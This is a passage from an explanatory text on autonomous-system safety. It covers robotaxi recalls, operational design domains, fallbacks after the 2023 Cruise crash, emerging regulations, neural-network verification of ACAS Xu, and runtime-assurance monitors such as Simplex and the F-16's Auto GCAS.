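It is harder to establish what Waymo's designers had foreseen, because outsiders have to infer it mostly from the recall reports. The cars already stopped for school buses and detected flood water. They evidently had some ability to recognise work zones too, since the June remedy was meant to improve it. In these three cases the designers knew about the condition but got the response wrong. The traffic break is the condition they are most likely to have missed, although that would be a strange omission for a company that does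 so much of its business in California.

Hogan sees the traffic break as a sign that driving is social as well as rule-bound. He suggests that developers will have to solve such situations one by one, as human drivers do. But when Hogan encountered his own first traffic break, he had never heard of the practice. He was confused, so he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He relied on a general habit of caution instead of a specific rule, which is closer to what Koopman recommends than to a series of recalls.

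Recalls are a poor sample for judging how often cars meet events nobody had listed. A company is more likely to recall its cars over a fault that repeats and has a cause it can name. If a car mishandles something bizarre once, with no harm done, the public may never hear of it.

They do cast doubt on one assumption in the heavy-tail arithmetic, that a fix removes a kind of surprise for good. If the fixes for two kinds don't work in the car with only ten, its rate of surprises stops falling at 20% of where it started, however far it drives. Surprises in work zones recurred after Waymo's changes in April, and again after the update in June.

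Whether the November entries were the same kind of event as those in May depends on how you classify them. Waymo attributes them to "unusual circumstances", and some may well have been new if each layout of cones and traffic counts as a separate kind of event. The DMV used one broad category, cars driving into active work zones. That is probably the better choice for a regulator, because the danger to workers is the same whichever gap in the cones the car came through.

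## Operational envelopes, and what a system does on leaving them

Developers who can't prepare a system for every condition can restrict the conditions in which it operates. A system's operational envelope is the stated set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. For road vehicles, engineers call this the operational design domain (ODD).

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering society SAE. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A newer standard, ISO 34503, gives developers a common format for describing an ODD, with broad groups of conditions divided into narrower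 ones. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, it applies mainly to vehicles at levels 3 and 4 of SAE's scale, which drive themselves only in some conditions. A level 5 vehicle could drive itself everywhere, so its ODD would be unlimited.

Operational design domains (ODDs) vary widely. ASAM, an industry standards association, gives the examples of a slow shuttle that shares fixed city routes with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system that works only on divided four-lane roads in dry weather.

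### From a list to a set of tests

An ODD does nothing by itself while a car is driving. The car needs a way to test each entry. An invented ODD for a small robotaxi service might look like this:

| Condition | Entry in the ODD | Test while driving |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | City streets with a limit of 50 km/h or less | Look up this street and the next on the map |
| Speed | At most 50 km/h | Compare the wheel sensors with satellite positioning |
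| Rain | At most 4 mm an hour | Read the rain sensor |
| Light | Daylight or working street lamps | Measure the brightness of the camera images |
| Map coverage | Streets surveyed in the past 90 days | Check the survey date, and compare the mapped lane edges with those the cameras detect |
| Connectivity | Replies from remote staff's computers within half a second | Send a test message every second and time the reply |

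The speed entry is the easiest to keep to because the car controls its own speed. The others depend on conditions outside the car, and their tests need a margin for error. Suppose the rain sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 mm an hour. If the car pulls over when the reading passes 4 mm an hour, it will miss about half the occasions when the true rate is just above 4. If it pulls over at a reading of 2, it will catch about 98% of them, but it will also often stop in rain it could have handled.

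The car also needs time to respond. Braking gently from 50 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 7 seconds and 48 metres, so the car has to check that the road ahead is within the ODD, as well as the road it is on. A map can show that the next street is outside the ODD but can't predict a cloudburst. If the rain hovers around the limit, a car with a single threshold will keep stopping and setting off again. Engineers usually avoid this by setting a stricter threshold for resuming than for stopping.

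### Aircraft and software agents

Engineers defined operational envelopes for aircraft long before they did so for self-driving cars. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and wing loads within which it can fly safely. These limits depend on one another. For example, a light aircraft that stalls at 50 knots in level flight stalls at about 71 knots in a level turn at a 60-degree bank, because its wings then carry twice the load and the stalling speed rises with the square root of the load.

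A flight envelope involves only a few quantities, and engineers can calculate most of it from physics and confirm it with test flights. An operational design domain (ODD) describes streets, weather and other people's behaviour, and there is no theory from which engineers can derive a complete list of the things that matter.

Developers of software agents limit the agent's actions more often than the conditions it operates in. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent can read orders but not change customers' addresses. It can refund up to £50 per order and £500 a day. It needs a staff member's approval to delete records or take any other irreversible step. An ordinary program between the agent and the shop's systems checks every request before carrying it out.

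These checks are more dependable than a rain sensor, because a program can read the amount of a refund exactly. They also hold in conditions nobody foresaw. But the agent can still send ten £50 refunds to the wrong people without breaking a rule. The ban on irreversible steps also depends on somebody deciding which steps are irreversible. Staff can restore a deleted file if last night's backup worked, but they can't recall an email that revealed a customer's address to a stranger.

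### Why an envelope helps

Nobody can say what a driverless car will do in every possible situation, so engineers define an operational design domain (ODD) and ask narrower questions that they have some chance of answering. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer must demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control back to a human driver. If the developer can't show that the vehicle is safe within the ODD, the remedy may be to make the ODD smaller.

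A simple formula shows how much depends on what happens when a car leaves its ODD. Suppose it leaves *E* times in a million miles and fails to notice a share *m* of these exits. If a missed exit injures someone with probability *a*, and the response to a detected exit does so with probability *b*, the expected number of injuries per million miles is:

*E*[*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*]

Suppose the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD) 100 times per million miles and fails to detect 5% of those exits. If a missed exit has a 1 in 50 chance of causing an injury (*a*) and the car's response to a detected exit has a 1 in 1,000 chance (*b*), missed exits cause 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 injuries per million miles and the responses cause 95 × 0.001 = 0.095. Perfect detection would reduce the total from 0.195 to 0.1, and the car's responses would cause all the remaining injuries. The formula counts only departures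 from the listed conditions.

### When the list omits what matters

Jang, whose insurance model forecasts crash rates in new cities, points out that two cities may match on the features a forecaster has recorded but differ in how pedestrians behave or how engineers time the signals. Distance is also a poor guide to similarity, as he considers downtown Phoenix more like downtown Austin than like its own suburbs. He trained a neural network to measure how similar cities are for forecasting crashes, but calculated that its advantage over simpler measures would be detectable only with data from about twelve cities, and he had crash data from four. It may therefore be some time before researchers can tell from crash records which variables an ODD should include.

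A company may not need to name every variable if it keeps its cars in one place. Confining a service to a few districts of Phoenix limits it to local driving habits and traffic signals and excludes snow, even if nobody listed those conditions. This is probably the best protection an ODD offers against omissions, but it works only while the place stays much the same, and it covers only the car's surroundings. It doesn't cover the number of other cars requesting help at the same moment, which mattered a good deal in the San Francisco power cut.

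Another reply is to treat anything not on the list as outside the ODD. If the list permits only dry weather and rain, the rule excludes hail even if nobody thought of it. But the car still needs a way to tell hail from rain.

### Noticing the exit

To detect that it has left its operational design domain, a car often has to rely on the same sensors that the new conditions are impairing. If a film of dirt on a camera hides a cyclist, software that checks the camera's images for faults may miss the dirt too.

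In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft by hand. Without consistent airspeed readings, the flight-control computers also dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. The system had detected a problem and handed over control, but the same fault had also removed information and protection that the pilots needed.

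A condition in an operational design domain (ODD) is of little use if the car can't tell whether it holds. The online glossary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system for freeways in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. In May 2026, Waymo cars failed to recognise a work zone, so a "no construction" condition would not have kept them out of it. That November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways altogether, a limit that a car can check from its position on the map.

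Engineers have also tried to detect unfamiliar conditions without listing them. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how much it differs from the training examples. The score may be based on the classifier's confidence, though this can be high even when the classifier mislabels a boat as a car. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal description of an image lies from its descriptions of the training images, or how much the outputs of several separately trained networks differ.

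Researchers commonly measure such a detector by the chance that it gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing would achieve 50%. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, one of the stronger methods achieved about 96% on images very unlike the training photographs, such as close-ups of textures, and about 78% on unfamiliar objects that resembled the familiar ones. Performance was lower still when the familiar images included blurred or restyled pictures, which suggests that a car could struggle to tell a strange object from an ordinary one in the rain.

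If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at 78% has to flag about 71% of familiar images to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. At 96%, it still has to flag about 20%. These results are for single photographs, and a car has many frames and several kinds of sensor, so it can probably do better. But false alarms would remain a problem even for a much better detector. If one scene in 10,000 is outside the ODD, a detector that catches 95% of those scenes and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest will raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one.

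Developers can use sources of information that don't fail at the same time as the car's own sensors, such as a weather service or staff who close flooded streets on the map. They can also make the car's first response to an alarm a mild one. Slowing down and leaving more room for 100 false alarms causes some delay, but pulling over for each one adds 100 manoeuvres, each with its own small risk.

### Fallbacks

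A fallback is the simpler behaviour a system switches to when it can't continue safely. For a self-driving car, it usually ends in what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, this condition need not carry the lowest possible risk. J3016 requires only that the car be stable and stopped, and that the risk of a crash be reduced. Stopping at the kerb is usually safe, but stopping on a level crossing is not.

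Other systems may not be able to stop safely. An aircraft that loses its radio link has to keep flying, and a software agent can do damage by halting at the wrong moment. If an agent is moving customer records from one database to another and stops after deleting the old copies but before writing the new ones, the records are lost. Programmers prevent this by grouping the steps into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do, but a car's movements can't be undone in this way.

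Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ranked faults in five degraded states by how much driving ability the car had left, and the car's fallback depended on the state. With a minor fault, the car finished its shift or its trip. With a more serious one, it pulled over to a safe place at the side of the road. With less ability still, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and if it had lost its main driving functions completely, it stopped quickly in its lane. The car could also carry out a fallback after a collision, and it dragged a pedestrian while doing so on 2 October 2023.

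### The Cruise crash

Cruise (2024) published a law firm's report on the crash together with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent depended on data from Cruise, and the public version has many passages blacked out, but it gives a detailed account of what the car did.

At about 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing the far side of the junction against the signal passed in front of the Cruise car and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

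| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

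Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The car's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact had occurred. It was supposed to make an emergency stop after hitting a person in front, but pull over and stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. The software worked out the location from its record of nearby objects just before the impact. But the pedestrian was lying so low and so close that the laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car and selected the pull-over response.

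A second error was in the car's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, so it had no need to move. It would probably have stayed where it was if either the map or its estimate of where the impact occurred had been right.

Cruise's designers had evidently planned for the car hitting a pedestrian, since it had an emergency stop for that purpose, but they seem not to have allowed for a pedestrian too low for the sensors to locate. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed, so this was the kind of weakness that ISO 21448 covers. Nothing in the published account suggests that the car had left its ODD. It was on a mapped city street with a 25 mph limit. A test of road type, speed or map coverage would have found no problem except perhaps the mislabelled lane.

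A much cruder check ended the drag. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, so one wheel turned further than the others, and the software treated the difference as a fault and stopped the car. It had still not recognised that anyone was there. Koopman notes that without this check the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The check helped because it depended on the wheels' motion rather than on the software's mistaken estimate of her position.

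Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for them. He suspects that Cruise wanted its cars out of the way quickly because the public had criticised earlier ones for blocking traffic. That criticism was reasonable, and a car that waits for staff may wait a long time if hundreds of other cars are calling. Still, serious collisions are rare and a stationary car on a 25 mph street mostly delays other people, so waiting looks like the better rule there, though it would not be on a level crossing.

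Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023. The company said in the recall, as quoted by NHTSA, that after some collisions its cars might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". It said this could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

### What regulators require

Regulators generally let the manufacturer choose the operational design domain (ODD) and then hold it to that choice. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars made companies state the ODD and certify that the car couldn't drive itself outside it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires them to recognise the limits of their ODD and to reach a minimal risk condition when they can't continue.

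The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, and a parallel technical regulation for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that an official had told AFP he expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because countries have six months after being notified of a new UN regulation to object, and it enters into force only if too few object to block it (European Commission, 2025).

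The rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer still defines its own ODD. AVSC, an industry consortium, defends this on the grounds that the ODD is part of a product's design and outsiders are poorly placed to specify it. But two companies may describe the same street in different terms, which makes their ODDs hard to compare. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the omissions from the first version include a common ODD taxonomy and remote assistance.

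The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for fallbacks, which is more accurate than "minimal". Under an SAE proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a car that leaves its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location while obeying traffic rules. SAE also found a gap in the reporting duties, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers have to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition, but as the text stood in April, they did not have to report under that heading when a car reached one in an unsafe place or came into conflict with others on the way.

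On that reading, Cruise's pull-over would not have counted as a failed fallback, because the car came to a stop. The company would presumably have had to report the injury under another heading. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters amended the fallback requirements again before the June vote, so the final text may be stricter.

Work on the next version has begun. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A paper NHTSA submitted the same month, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists work zones, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash as possible chapters.

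## Proving and enforcing limits on behaviour

Besides restricting the conditions in which a system works (its operational envelope), engineers can restrict what the system does. If they can show that every action it might take keeps it within some limit, nobody has to predict which action it will take. For example, if a bank enforces a £500 minimum balance, a software agent can't take the account below £500, whatever it tries to buy.

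Engineers can use verification to prove, before a system goes into use, that its design can't break a limit. They can also use runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor enforces the limit while the system runs by overriding the complex controller when necessary. Both guarantees hold only while certain assumptions about the machine and its surroundings are true.

### Specification, model and proof

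Verification needs a specification, which states the limit precisely enough for a computer to check, and a model, which describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings can behave. A proof then shows that nothing the model allows can break the specification.

One example is the drone whose autopilot halves its sideways offset every second. The specification is that the drone stays within 2 metres of its planned line. The model includes an assumption, absent from the earlier calculation, that no gust pushes the drone more than 1 metre in a second. If the offset is at most 2 metres, the autopilot reduces it to at most 1 metre, and the next gust can bring it back to at most 2. A drone that starts within 2 metres of the line therefore stays within 2 metres for any length of flight and any sequence of such gusts, whereas a thousand test flights would check only a thousand sequences.

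The proof applies only to the model, though. A gust of 1.5 metres could carry the drone 2.5 metres off its line, and the arithmetic would still be correct but would no longer describe the flight.

### A collision-avoidance system made of neural networks

The best-studied example in neural network verification is a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft is nearby, ACAS Xu gives the drone one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second).

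Its developers first stored the best advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which they feared was too big for certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach similar altitudes. That network uses the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds to score each of the five possible pieces of advice, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

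Developers had tested earlier systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distance and speed vary continuously, so there are always untested values between the tested ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, instead wrote down ten properties and tried to prove each one for every input in a stated range. In words, the third property is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict". As inequalities, it is:

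If 1,500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v* ≥ 980 and *w* ≥ 960,

then *C* > min(*L*₁, *L*₂, *R*₁, *R*₂).

Here *ρ* is the distance in feet, *θ* is the intruder's direction from the drone's nose and *ψ* is the angle between their headings, both in radians. The drone's speed is *v* and the intruder's is *w*, in feet per second. *C* is the score for "clear of conflict", and the other four letters are the scores for the weak and strong turns. An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a *ψ* of 3.10 or more means the two aircraft are flying in almost exactly opposite directions.

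A computer can check this for infinitely many inputs because each network calculates with 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. For any fixed choice of which units pass numbers on, the network reduces to simple sums, and standard methods can check the inequality. But 300 units have 2^300 possible on–off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

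A much smaller network shows how to avoid checking every combination. Suppose its output is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), where *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit gives at most 1, but this only proves that the output is at most 2. Splitting the range at 0 gives a tighter limit. When *x* is 0 or more, the second unit gives 0, so the output is at most 1. When *x* is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the output is again at most 1, so these two checks cover every value of *x*.

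Most of the leading tools now calculate bounds on what each unit can produce and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. Reluplex also put off splitting as long as possible. Katz and colleagues often found that after it had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds settled the rest.

Reluplex's proofs took a long time in 2017. It proved the third property for 42 networks in a total of 7.8 hours, or about 11 minutes each. The first property took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. It never settled the seventh property. This was still a large advance, since the best general-purpose solver the team tried could solve only three of eight simpler problems within four hours each.

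Verifying the same networks is now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 questions about them within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample, an input that violates it, in the other 47. The hardware differed from that used in 2017, so comparing the results doesn't show how much the methods alone have improved.

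The 47 counterexamples may be less alarming than they sound, because Katz and colleagues had already found 36 violations and considered most of them harmless. The competition also applies some properties to networks they were not meant for. The third property, for example, originally excluded three networks that the system uses when its last advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least a minute from reaching similar altitudes.

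Verification tools can be wrong. In the competition's main track, 94 results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it over two months with an AI coding assistant. But the organisers usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample, so a mistake shared by all the tools can go unnoticed.

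Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but the computer running the network rounds them, so the network's actual output can differ from the proven one when the scores are nearly equal. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### From one piece of advice to a whole flight

The third property covers only one piece of advice, which comes very late. At the speeds the property specifies, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so an intruder 1,800 feet away is less than a second from impact. In that time, a drone flying at 980 feet per second that immediately began its strongest turn would move only about 22 feet sideways. A network can therefore satisfy the property and still let the aircraft collide. Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the advice avoids collisions, and left that to later work.

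Such a proof has to cover the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the drone's course, which changes the network's next inputs. In one method, reachability analysis, a program starts with the set of states the aircraft might be in. A state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that describes the aircraft at one moment. The program works out all the advice the network could give in those states, then every state the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeats the process from those new states. If none of these sets contains a collision, no flight that starts in the original set can end in a collision during the period covered. If a set lies entirely inside an earlier one, as with the drone's 2-metre band, the program may be able to show that the limit holds for ever.

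The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so programs enclose them in simpler shapes, which add states that the system can't reach. If a square turns through 45 degrees and a program encloses it in an upright square, the new square has twice the area. After ten such steps, the area has grown 1,024-fold. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. It can't make the analysis miss a real collision, but it can make it report collisions that could never happen.

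The computation required also grows steeply with the number of quantities in the state. If a program divides each quantity into 100 intervals, two quantities give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. Ten other road users, each with two coordinates for position and two for velocity, would add 40 more quantities. Representing regions with simpler shapes avoids listing every combination but is less precise. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that methods for finding safe regions generally don't scale to complex systems and may find a region much smaller than the true one.

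In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, tools had to determine whether a control system with a neural network would stay within its limits from every starting state in a bounded region. Three tools settled all 12 cases, with six proofs and six counterexamples, but none of the systems had more than six quantities in its state. Six quantities are enough to describe a simplified drone that moves only up, down and sideways, but not a taxi at a busy junction.

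### A monitor and a backup

An engineer who can't prove that a complex controller is safe can instead check its commands before they reach the motors. In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, a complex controller normally operates the machine, while a much simpler backup stands by that is certified to keep the machine within a safe region (*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2017). A monitor switches control between the two.

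*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the monitor's rule as a formula. If the complex controller proposes the action *u*, and the backup's action is *b*, the machine carries out:

*u*, if the predicted next state is in the safe region; otherwise *b*.

The safe region has to exclude accidents and any state from which an accident is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. A state is safe only if the backup can keep the car away from the wall from then on.

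Engineers can calculate the safe region in advance, or have the monitor simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends safely. Simulation is usually more practical for complicated machines, but the further ahead it runs, the more a small sensor error can distort it. The manoeuvre must also end somewhere the machine can remain, which for a fixed-wing aircraft might mean circling in clear air.

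Because the proof covers only the monitor and the backup, the complex controller can be a neural network of any size, or a person. Developers can also update the controller without repeating the proof, which would be a considerable advantage for a company that often updates its robotaxis.

ASTM, a standards organisation, published a standard for using this approach in aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. Developers can use it with off-the-shelf software that wasn't written to aerospace standards, but ASTM requires the safety components around that software to meet whatever level of assurance a safety assessment sets.

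*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, describes a design that aims to keep a learned component from compromising safety, even though the component may still behave unexpectedly. This works only if the monitor recognises every unsafe action in time and the backup works when it takes over.

### Changing an action as little as possible

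Switching to a backup is abrupt. A control barrier function lets a monitor adjust the complex controller's command by just enough to keep the machine safe. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, then allow only actions that satisfy:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a*·*h*

The left side is the rate at which *h* is changing, and *a* is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition lets *h* fall quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all at the edge of the safe region, where *h* is zero. So *h* is always at least *h*(0)·*e*^(−*at*), where *h*(0) is its starting value, and a machine that starts inside the safe region never leaves it.

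Suppose a robot is rolling towards a wall and *h* is its distance from the wall in metres. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed, so the condition limits the speed to *a*·*h*. If *a* is 0.5 per second, the limit is 5 metres per second when the robot is 10 metres away and 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away. If the controller requests 3 metres per second, the monitor allows it at 10 metres but reduces it to 2 metres per second at 4 metres.

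The robot must also be able to slow down that quickly. Following the limit exactly requires a deceleration of *a*²*h*, which is 2.5 m/s² at 10 metres but 10 m/s² at 40 metres, more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. For a car, engineers have to define *h* so that it allows for stopping distance.

Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier functions make smooth corrections and interfere very little. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) rates them less highly, because the monitor has to solve an optimisation problem as it runs and its commands can chatter, jumping rapidly back and forth. The paper favours Simplex for machines with little computing power.

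### A braking monitor on a wet road

Suppose a monitor has to stop a car from hitting a stationary obstacle. If the car is travelling at speed *v*, the brakes take effect after a delay *t* and they then slow the car at a rate *b*, the distance it needs is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car travels 7.5 metres before the brakes take effect and another 22.5 metres while braking, so it needs 30 metres to stop. The monitor also needs a margin for the distance the car can travel between checks. If it lets the complex controller drive only while the obstacle is further away than the stopping distance plus this margin, and otherwise brakes, the car always stops in time. With ten checks a second, the margin is 1.5 metres, so the monitor has to act at 31.5 metres.

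On a wet road, the same car may slow at only 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 7.5 + 45 = 52.5 metres to stop. If the monitor still brakes at 30 metres, the car reaches the obstacle at about 10.6 metres per second, or 38 kilometres an hour. Every component has worked as designed and the proof contains no error, but the limit was proved for a dry road and doesn't hold on a wet one.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

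The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which they may do when disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

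According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, the system compares the aircraft's satellite-derived position and projected path with a digital terrain map. If a collision is about to become unavoidable, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover when the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system took control and levelled it out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

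Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably an older count, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Both organisations helped develop it. The saves are good evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive is unlikely to recover without it. But they don't establish the 98% figure, which would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

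Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that pulled up whenever the ground was close would interfere with their flying. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, has a requirement that Auto GCAS "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". The system therefore waits until the last moment. The student's aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so in a dive like his, acting a second earlier would mean taking control about 900 feet higher. Activating that early would make the system safer in some dives, but it would also interrupt a lot of deliberate low flying.

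Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test team completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours before the system entered service. These recoveries are strong evidence that the aircraft can perform the manoeuvre. Evidence about false alarms has to come mainly from ordinary low flying, when no recovery is needed.

Auto GCAS's task is also fairly easy compared with that of a monitor in a driverless taxi. Engineers can map terrain in advance, and pulling up is nearly always a safe response. A taxi's monitor has to track moving pedestrians, and braking hard may cause a rear-end collision.

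### When the specification is wrong

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it is the system that was needed. Validation matters because even a flawless proof can establish a property that doesn't make anyone safer.

When a network fails a check, it can be hard to tell whether the mistake is in the network or in the specification, as two of the ACAS Xu properties show. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues checked. They later decided that these failures were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the mistake was in the specification. The eighth property also failed, but in that case the network disagreed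 with the table it was supposed to reproduce, and the team planned to retrain it.

Engineers who prove the wrong property have little reason to look at the problem again, whereas a failed proof at least makes someone look at it. For example, a proof that Waymo's cars always slow down for floodwater on fast roads would not have prevented the incident in San Antonio, where a car slowed down and then drove into the water.

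Defenders of formal methods can fairly reply that designers always have some idea of what a system should do, and that writing it down precisely lets other people find the mistakes in it. A broad specification is also harder to get wrong. "Never enter water deeper than 10 centimetres" would have ruled out what happened in San Antonio, whereas a rule about slowing down would not. But it is much harder to prove that a car will obey the broad rule, because the car has to measure the depth.

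### What the model leaves out

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer applies if a real system deviates significantly from its model. This limitation is most relevant to unforeseen conditions, since engineers can't model something that hasn't occurred to them.

They don't have to name every condition, though, if they can put a bound on the effects. A proof that assumes only that the car can slow at 2.5 metres per second squared or more covers rain, wet leaves, worn tyres and even a cooking oil spill that nobody thought of, so long as the brakes can still achieve that rate. On ice they might achieve only 1 metre per second squared, so the proof would not apply, and the car would need 120 metres to stop from 15 metres per second.

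Other people's behaviour is harder to bound. In the Cruise crash, the pedestrian landed in the car's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the car hit her at 18.6 mph. With the dry-road figures above, a car at that speed needs about 11 metres to stop, so a braking monitor could have reduced the force of the first impact but not prevented it. To guarantee that a moving car never hits anyone, engineers have to assume that nobody will suddenly appear within its stopping distance. Without that assumption, they could not prove any speed much above zero safe on a city street.

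### What the sensors report

The ACAS Xu proofs take the distance to the intruder as given, and the braking monitor does the same with the distance to the obstacle. Each guarantee applies only if that distance is correct, or wrong by no more than a stated amount. If the sensors miss the obstacle, the monitor does not stop the car.

Ideally, the proof would begin with the camera image, but a computer cannot check a specification such as "the network detects every pedestrian", because nobody can define mathematically which images contain a pedestrian. Researchers usually prove only that the network's answer stays the same if a particular image changes very slightly. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, no colour value could change by more than 1 part in 255. In another, the camera moved by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Even then, the best tool left 40 of 200 questions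 about one group of image classifiers unanswered, although the people who set them had removed the easiest ones.

A more ambitious approach is to include a model of the camera. One group trained a neural network to generate pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four further inputs to vary the surroundings. They connected it to a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. A verification tool can then check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance throughout a range of inputs. The best tools settled 20 of 21 such questions, but in 12 of them the answer was a counterexample, an input for which the estimate was too far off. The pictures measured at most 64 by 64 pixels, and a proof covers only the scenes that the generator can produce.

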